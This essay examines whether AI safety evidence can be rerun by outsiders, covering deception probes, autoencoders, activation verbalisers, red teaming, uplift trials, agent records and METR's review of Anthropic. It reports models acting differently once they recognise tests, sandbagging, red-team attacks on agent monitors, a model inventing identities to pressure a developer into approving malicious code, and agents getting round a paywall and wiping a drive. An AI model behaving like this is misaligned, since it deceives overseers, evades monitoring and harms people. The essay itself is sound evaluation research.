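*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the final figure. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper made the same point. On a labelled set of 164 pairs, the model identified 61 of 70 matches and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 other pairs. The study recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, randomly varying the papers and both error rates, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

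They had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. This assumption is often doubtful in safety tests. Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy changed with the tested model, the type of attack and the subject of the request. A developer therefore can't safely use a judge's error rates on last year's model to correct a new model's score. A good model also rarely gives harmful replies, so testers may have to collect them from other models or with stronger attacks to estimate *t*.

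The correction is least helpful when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that reported no failures in a batch from customer-transaction agents, although it recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had identified. If a judge catches 20% of harmful replies and raises no false alarms, zero flags in 300 replies put the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge. If nobody has measured how much the judge misses, zero flags set no upper limit.

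## Can readings of a model's internals count?

People can label a sample of replies to check an LLM judge, but they can't tell from a safe reply whether the model gave it only because it recognised a test. To find out, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token while producing its output. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from these numbers.

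A claim based on a probe depends on training the probe, applying it to the model's activations, and deciding what its score means. A third party with good records and the model's weights can rerun the first two steps, but the third is an inference that no rerun can settle.

### Applying a finished probe

Let *h* be the activations at one layer of the model, *w* a list of weights of the same length, and *b* a constant. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

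score = *w*·*h* + *b*.

The probe flags a text if its score is above a chosen threshold. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose *h* = (2.0, 1.0, 0.90), *w* = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and *b* = −0.3. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.08 − 0.3 = 1.88. With a threshold of 1.90, the probe doesn't flag the text. If a different rounding order raises the last activation to 0.92, the score becomes 1.904 and the probe flags it. The probe would flag a text that scored 3.50 with or without that change. A tester can therefore report how many scores are close enough to the threshold for rounding to change the result.

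A probe reading is easier to repeat than a reply, because the checker can feed the stored transcript through the model in one pass, as an auditor does with Token-DiFR. A developer could also save the activations so that anyone could recalculate the scores on a laptop. One layer's activations for 400 replies of 100 tokens take up about 320 megabytes, at 4,000 16-bit numbers per token. But saved activations, like saved transcripts, don't show that the model ever produced them, so the strict rule would still require running the transcript through the model.

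Some tools that read out more than one property are equally easy to rerun. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It uses one fixed linear map per layer, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released the code and the maps.

### Training the probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a common method for training deception probes. They presented about 200 short factual statements to the model as its own replies, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true instead.

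The random seed should hardly matter here, because the probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This has a single best solution, and any competent program should end up very close to it. The designer's choices matter much more. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the wording explained 71.0%.

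A developer could publish one of those 2,000 probes with everything needed to retrain it, and never mention the other 1,999.

With the standard wording, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten sets of honest and deceptive replies, with a mean of 0.689. The lowest AUC came from a test in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, the AUC was 0.518, about the same as guessing. Natarajan and colleagues note that the same recipe had scored above 0.96 on sandbagging in the study that introduced it.

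Better wording helped a little. The probe that did best on a small validation sample had a mean AUC of 0.721 across the ten sets. Picking the best probe for each set raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results, so the figure is an upper bound and not a fair estimate. Probes trained on part of a test set and applied to the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contain the information, but a probe detects it reliably only after training on the same kind of deception, and an auditor of a new model doesn't usually know which kind to train on.

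### What the score means

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and then identified lies about science and history with an AUC of 1.0. Anyone with the files could probably repeat this result. But the lies all followed the same template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned the template rather than deception. Rerunning the experiment would give 1.0 under either explanation. A better test would train the probe on one format of lie and apply it to another.

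A probe's label is not a reliable guide to what it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some probes presented as deception detectors had in effect learned to detect only lies, though a model can also deceive with true statements. A truth probe trained on bare factual statements could struggle with ordinary chat. Natarajan and colleagues also cite work in which deception probes flagged fiction and role-play.

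*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a larger failure in truth probes trained only on cases where the model was compliant. When the model was deceptive, these probes scored an AUC near zero, which means they ranked nearly everything backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000. The likely reason is that when a model answers honestly, what it is about to write always matches the truth, so a probe can learn to track either one, but when the model lies, the two differ. Rerunning the first kind of probe exactly would reproduce its almost entirely wrong rankings.

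Further training can also break a probe, so evidence that it works on one snapshot of a model may not carry over to the next. The same paper cites an experiment on four models in which the mean AUC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training did not target the probe. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the damage varied a lot.

Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. In their survey of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A researcher can get stronger evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

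### Features that depend on the seed

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, without anyone choosing the features in advance. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and describe what it seems to represent. Some hoped this would produce a complete list of a model's features, so they could check that none represented, say, an intention to deceive.

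That hope requires the list to be the same every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They represented each feature as a direction and matched features between the two autoencoders in two separate ways. They counted a feature as shared if both ways gave it the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With about 33,000 features on a much smaller model, 42% were shared. Even after nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of an average run's features had appeared in no other run.

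Many of the unshared features had sensible descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than the definitive list of features a model uses.

The strict rule would allow claims based on features that depend on the random seed. If the developer recorded the seed and made the training deterministic, a third party could retrain the autoencoder and get every feature back, including the 70% that would disappear with another seed. A developer could also train several autoencoders and publish one with no alarming features, just as it could choose a favorable seed for a refusal test.

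Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the seventh layer of GPT-2, a small older model. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. They classed 52.2% of the features as stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 9.8% as unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These higher figures are compatible with the earlier 30%, which came from a larger model, a much larger autoencoder and a stricter definition of a match.

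They also found that the unstable features together occupy roughly the same region of the activations in every run. For example, suppose one run finds three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also perpendicular and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule none of the first run's features has a match in the second.

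Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable features, which is roughly the number of independent directions each set uses. It was 59–65% of the width of the activations for the unstable features and 80–81% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also approximated those in other runs well. In an artificial dataset, they placed 20 of the true features in a shared plane. Each reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the autoencoders partly recovered the plane.

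This answers part of the objection. If a safety claim concerns activity in a certain region, someone can check it with a new seed, even if the individual features change. The unstable features also matter less, since removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But a region that takes up about 60% of the available dimensions isn't very specific, and a claim that no feature represents deception still depends on which features a run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that shared regions explain every unstable feature.

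As a control, researchers trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of features that stayed stable across seeds fell sharply. This is probably their most useful result for a tester, because changing the seed exposed meaningless features that looked convincing and would have passed an exact replay.

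### Activations turned into text

Researchers have also developed several tools that translate activations directly into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains one of them, which starts from three copies of a language model:

1. The target model processes a text, and the tool records one of its activations.
2. The verbaliser takes the activation and writes a description in English.
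3. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, though they found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

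The verbaliser is a language model, so others can reproduce its sampled descriptions if the seeds are recorded. But sampling several descriptions of the same activation and counting how often a theme appears is more informative. Anthropic also looks for themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods, because the descriptions sometimes include details that are not in the text.

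Accurately reconstructing a model's activations from a description does not show that the description is correct. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one tool's training on implausible descriptions. By the end, its reconstructions explained 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for the normal tool. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows one way this can happen. In an artificial setting where the truth was known, verbalisers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information needed to rebuild the activation. The share of statements that the reconstruction relied on differed from the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

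Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the descriptions became better at predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method slows the growth of these errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests several causes, including that the verbaliser is itself a language model and may fill gaps with plausible text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a related tool for explaining autoencoder features, reports that each version was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results depend on the random seed.

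Another objection is that the verbaliser might guess what text the model was reading and paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against this. Its experiments used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers trained only on the original, unaltered models stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts were the same whatever the secret word was, so paraphrasing the prompt could not have revealed it, though paraphrasing hints in the model's replies might have.

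Anthropic already uses its text tool, including to audit Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before their release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. An alarm that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if people investigate before acting on it, but a published claim that a model is safe needs better support.

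### What exclusion would cost

Readings of internals are most valuable when a model behaves differently when tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

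An exact rerun could have reproduced both the original 0% and the 8%, because subtracting a fixed list of numbers is as repeatable as any other step. The meaning of the 8% is less certain, since changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in unrelated ways. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show how much of the increase came from such disruption. Still, without any look at the internals, the tests would have suggested that the problem was solved.

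The text tools give similar warnings. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found that the tool's descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, though Claude never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that the tool reports suspicion everywhere. But the tool could still be paraphrasing the text in front of the model, since test scenarios often look artificial and a paraphrase might describe them that way.

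Anthropic also ran an exercise in which auditors had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with the text tool succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. The tool helped, but auditors who had it still usually failed.

Transcripts alone may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A rule that made internal readings harder to use would become more harmful as this continues.

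The strict rule excludes these readings when no third party can access the weights, not because they are random or imprecise. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than it is for ordinary replies. A customer can send prompts to a public service and compare refusal rates, but these services return text, not activations. Anthropic has released training code and finished text tools for several open models, but the tools that read Claude started as copies of Claude, so publishing them would mean publishing a version of its weights. Unless an auditor had access, the rule would exclude all of Anthropic's findings about unspoken suspicion.

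### What others would need to rerun a probe

To repeat a reading, an auditor with access to the snapshot would need:

- the exact tokens of every transcript, including the hidden instructions and the markers that separate turns
- the layer, the tokens used, and the rule for averaging over them
- the probe's weights *w*, the constant *b*, the threshold, and any rescaling applied to the activations first
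- the usual record of hardware, software and batch sizes, if the scores have to match bit for bit.

Retraining the probe also requires the training texts and their labels, the instructions given to the model, the strength of the penalty, and the seed if the method uses one. Retraining an autoencoder requires the order of the training data too. To rerun a text tool, the auditor needs the verbaliser's weights, sampling settings and seeds. Checking the reconstruction score also requires the reconstructor's weights. Running a text tool takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token in 400 replies of 100 tokens would take 12 million tokens.

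The auditor would still not know whether the probe detects deception. To help answer that, the developer should also disclose how many probes it tried and how it chose the threshold. It should report results on kinds of deception that were not in the training data, on harmless fiction and role-play, and on the snapshot that customers will use. An auditor who has the weights can also train a new probe on different examples.

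## What about human trials, red teaming and live use?

Refusal tests and probe readings are computations, so someone with the right access and records can run them again. Other safety evidence involves people, or websites and events that keep changing. Testers can record what happened and rerun parts of it, but they can't repeat the whole thing exactly.

| Evidence | What others can replay | What happens only once |
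|---|---|---|
| Human trials | The random assignment and the analysis | People learning and doing the tasks |
| Expert red teaming | A saved attack that worked | The search that led to it |
| Agents on live websites | The model's responses to saved pages | The websites and the people who use them |
| Monitoring of deployed models | The monitor's verdicts on stored conversations | What users chose to ask that month |
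| Incident reports | The model's actions, if the record is good enough | The circumstances and the damage |

### A trial with 153 beginners

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

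Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

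Anyone can rerun the group assignment in this trial to check that nobody steered the strongest participants into one group. An independent statistician assigned participants with a public program, using random numbers that NIST published at times registered in advance. The analysis code is also public, but rerunning the final version wouldn't reveal that the researchers lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial ended. They made this change before they knew who had used AI, and they disclosed it.

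Nobody can rerun the eight-week trial exactly. The participants know more now than they did at the start, and the available models changed during the trial, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out. A second trial with new people and newer models would be an independent replication, and a different result wouldn't show that the first was wrong.

The strict rule would exclude the trial but admit replayable scores from models that answer biology questions on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on a computer instead of in a laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and models working alone often did better than the beginners who had AI. The scores of models working alone are the easiest to replay, but they are the least direct evidence of what a beginner can do in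 a laboratory. Hong and colleagues conclude that such scores may overstate how much a model helps there. They also warn against treating the trial's result as a worst case, since both models and users are improving.

### Searching for failures

In red teaming, experts try to make a model or its safeguards fail. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody can rerun that exercise exactly, because another expert would try different things and the same expert already knows what works.

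Others can, however, repeat a successful attack if the tester saves the exact inputs and the developer keeps the snapshot and the software around it. The developer needs to keep the old version because developers fix what red teams find. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI and found weaknesses in its monitoring system as it stood in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Replaying the attacks on the old version would confirm that the weaknesses existed, and trying them on the new one would test the patches.

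A claim that a team searched for flaws and found none is much harder to check. A third party could rerun every failed attack and get the same result, but this wouldn't show that a better attack would fail too. The value of the claim depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and the team would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If they would find it only 15% of the time, the probability falls to about 46%.

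One way to estimate a team's detection rate is to plant a flaw and see whether the team finds it. Anthropic did much the same with a hidden motive, which the auditors usually missed. Automating the search and recording its seeds would let others replay the whole search, but readers would still need to know how often it misses flaws.

Readers can seldom make even a rough estimate from published red-team summaries. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a developer reporting that outside experts found no uplift above its threshold for weapons risks. They find that developers almost never publish the procedure behind such a claim or the reasons for the threshold.

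### Live websites and frozen ones

An agent that browses the web may see a different page each time it is tested. If the tester saves every page, a checker can feed them back to the same model snapshot and reproduce the agent's decisions. But the saved pages cover only what the agent visited in the original test, so if a checker changes one instruction and the agent clicks a different link, there is no saved page to show it. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites work that calls this the "Replay Divergence Problem".

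People's reactions can't be replayed. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The person maintained a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Others could reproduce the model's messages from a good record, but rerunning the whole test would mean pressuring someone again.

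Testers can avoid both problems by keeping the test environment fixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic made one of its evaluations reproducible by using a fixed index of about 100,000 human-verified web documents. If every model searches the same documents with the same software, changes in the news can't cause differences in their scores.

But a frozen web leaves out much of what makes the real one risky. Nobody answers the agent's messages or writes new pages designed to hijack it. The agent may look for something that isn't in the collection, and the collection goes out of date. An artificial web may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Frozen environments are best for comparing models and checking whether a fix works. Testers still need live websites to discover new kinds of failure, which they can then copy into a frozen environment for others to replay.

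### What agent records leave out

All of this assumes that the record of a run is complete. The July 2026 paper *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* tests whether records contain enough to reconstruct an agent's decision. Its software scores each of 12 items as 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, then averages the scores.

| Record | Score | Gaps that count most against it |
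|---|---|---|
| Public record of a coding session | 0.458 | Scope of the task, exact model version, identity of any scorer or monitor, replay reference, policy and replay notes |
| Public record of web research | 0.458 | Scope of the task, exact model version, raw messages and tool calls, replay reference, policy and replay notes |
| Log from Inspect, AISI's test software | 0.667 | Exact model version, replay reference, policy and replay notes |
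| Example built by hand | 0.833 | Policy and replay notes |

None of the four records met the conditions for a replay. The three real ones mention a model but don't identify the exact version, so a checker wouldn't know which snapshot to load. They also lack an adequate replay reference, an identifier that leads back to the original run. The policy notes should list the rules the agent was working under. Without that information, nobody can test whether it would have acted differently under other rules.

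Four records are far too few to show how common these gaps are, and the Inspect log came from a mock model. The result for the hand-built example was inevitable, because the software never marks the policy item as more than partly present. The scores may be too high, since two of the 12 items don't come from the record. The released version of the software also doesn't check for seeds or sampling settings, so even a record without gaps might not allow an exact replay.

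Developers can easily close some of the gaps by recording more details during a test, but they may be unable to recover those details a year later. The paper compares two invented records of the same conversation about a bill, both marked as successful. Adding the exact model version, a description of the scorer, and a named monitor with its scores raised the record's total from 0.542 to 0.667.

### Monitoring and incident reports

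Developers also monitor models after release, usually by having software scan conversations and agents' actions for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. This covers what real users do, which no test can fully anticipate. An auditor who has a stored conversation and the same version of the monitor can rerun the check. But the rate of harmful requests in October depends on who used the model that month and what they wanted, so a November measurement can't confirm the October figure. Developers also can't publish most of the conversations without violating their customers' privacy.

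An auditor should check what the monitor looked at. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* includes an invented record of a payments agent that took three risky steps. The record lists a monitor, but the monitor scored only one step and missed a transfer and the deletion of a record.

Incident reports cover harm or misbehaviour that nobody planned to study. Bot Mutiny summarises one from an internal statistics project at Anthropic, in which Claude, unasked, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia. With a full record, Anthropic could give the same model snapshot the same task and see how often it repeats the behaviour, but probably couldn't recreate the website as it was that day.

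In Solozobov's more destructive example, the agent software Antigravity 1.0 reportedly wiped a computer's D: drive in December 2025. The damage was obvious, but an investigator also has to establish who or what acted, with whose permission and on what basis. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases to test whether records are enough to establish these facts. In 75% of them, assuming that a log was sufficient because it existed overstated the evidence. That figure reflects how Solozobov designed the cases, so it isn't an estimate for real incidents.

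One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that it can't, because its strength depends on whether anyone would have noticed the failure. The same is true of an unsuccessful red-team search.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some outside evidence consists mainly of expert judgement about a company's private data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, there is less time to test each generation of models before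 the next.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can examine METR's method, see how much the answer changes with different assumptions, and test the released models themselves. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders can't run them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that even METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's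 internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR lists what it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't evaluate it. Even full access might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Others can't rerun the 80% figure because it is a judgement.

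METR's access still produced information that the public didn't have. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

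Since readers can't rerun the analysis, they have to consider how independent METR is. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. METR (2026) has criticised the company before, concluding in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

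METR's outside assessments also vary in depth. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

The strict rule would exclude all of these assessments. A better check would be to have a second evaluator study the same unredacted data and make its own estimate. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report too, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

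## What has machine learning learned from asking for rerunnable results?

Machine-learning researchers have spent years trying to get one another to publish work that others can rerun. Their main conferences have never required reruns to match bit for bit, and most don't require code. But the effort has produced useful figures on how authors respond to such requests and how often reruns succeed, and it has shown which errors remain after a successful rerun.

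### Checklists and badges

NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, started a reproducibility programme in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe its three parts in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Under a new policy, the conference expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors also had to fill in a checklist on details such as error bars and how they ran their experiments. The third part was a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers.

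The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy probably contributed to the rise, though ICML, another large conference, reached 67% that year by encouraging authors to submit code. Reviewers reported that code came with the paper in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of the papers.

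The ACM's badges, which predate the NeurIPS programme, distinguish three things that are often all called "reproducible". For the "available" badge, authors only have to put their material in a permanent public archive, whether or not it works, according to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*. For the "functional" badge, reviewers must find the material complete, documented and able to run, according to sysartifacts' *Badges*. For "results reproduced", another team must obtain the main results, partly with the authors' material. ACM asks that team to match the original measurement "with stated precision", which means within a tolerance rather than exactly. Authors can also show proprietary material to reviewers without releasing it to the public, and Vishwarupe and colleagues want to copy this for safety claims.

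### Where the requirements stand in 2026

The NeurIPS rules have changed little since 2019. The current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires the checklist and strongly encourages code, but doesn't require it. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they need not read the supplementary material, which usually contains the code. The reproducibility challenge has become an official track at the December 2026 conference. NeurIPS's announcement of the track, *MLRC 2026*, rejects the idea that a paper is simply reproducible or not, and asks for studies that test a paper's claims in new settings.

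Code sharing may now be declining. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) looked for public code from papers at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. It found code for roughly 40–50% of papers, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025. The 74.4% from 2019 came from one conference and counted code that authors supplied with the final paper, so the lower figures are not evidence that sharing has collapsed since then.

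In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure for NeurIPS 2025. They sampled 1,000 papers, and their software could fully check what the authors had released for 687. About 77% of the 687 came with code, including code in supplementary files. They then picked 100 papers, chose one central result from each, and had four AI agents try to reproduce it within a set tolerance.

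| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

(The remaining papers had no experiments or relied on material that nobody outside could get.)

The 41% isn't the share of papers that are correct, because the agents may have failed to reproduce some correct ones. They used only 29% of the available computing time on average in their failed attempts, so they gave up early in most of them, and none of the four agents ran on the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But the drop from 41% to 15% suggests that missing material makes reproduction much harder.

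Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger effort in the summer of 2026, in which 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from that year's conference. An automatic judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a paper until someone finds out why it failed.

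### A wrong conclusion that reruns perfectly

Researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on another to find out how well it predicts. Data leakage happens when information from the test set reaches the training process. The model then does better on the test than it would on new data.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan found 17 fields in which researchers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. The count includes only papers that somebody had checked, so the real number is presumably higher.

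They also worked through one case in detail. Several papers in political science had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. The data had many gaps, as data on poor and unstable countries often do. In one of the papers, the researchers filled the gaps in the training and test data together.

Suppose a country's record in the test set has no figure for economic growth. A program fills the gap using similar records, some of which are also in the test set. The estimated figure then contains some information about data that should have been kept from the model, and flexible models are good at using such information. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this and similar errors in the other papers, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

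Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the mistake, because the program would have filled the same gaps with the same numbers and again shown the complex model winning. Even if the researchers had fixed every seed and rounding step, so that the evidence satisfied the strict rule, the conclusion would still have been wrong.

Hicsonmez and colleagues list other mistakes that a rerun repeats. Some researchers let a model train on unlabelled test data. Others watch the test score during training and stop when it peaks, or leave difficult examples out of the test. These mistakes may be visible in the code, but someone reading only the paper would not know about them.

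### Drummond's objection

In *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009), Chris Drummond of Canada's National Research Council argued that machine learning researchers were wrong to ask for identical repetitions, which he considered the weakest possible confirmation of a result. The more a second experiment differs from the first, he argued, the more it adds, so scientists should "replicate the result not the experiment".

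Drummond's example is the speed of light. In 1671, Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred to explain the timings by something peculiar about Jupiter and its moons. Repeating the observations would have produced the same timings without ruling out that explanation. Bradley's 1729 work on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, which had nothing to do with Jupiter, convinced most scientists that Rømer was right.

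Likewise, testing a model on new prompts reveals more about its safety than running the old ones again.

Drummond accepts that an exact repetition can show whether someone did the experiment, but doubts that fraud is common enough in machine learning to justify the work. That objection is weaker for safety claims, because the company that publishes a refusal rate also sells the model, and outsiders often lack the weights they would need to run a better experiment of their own.

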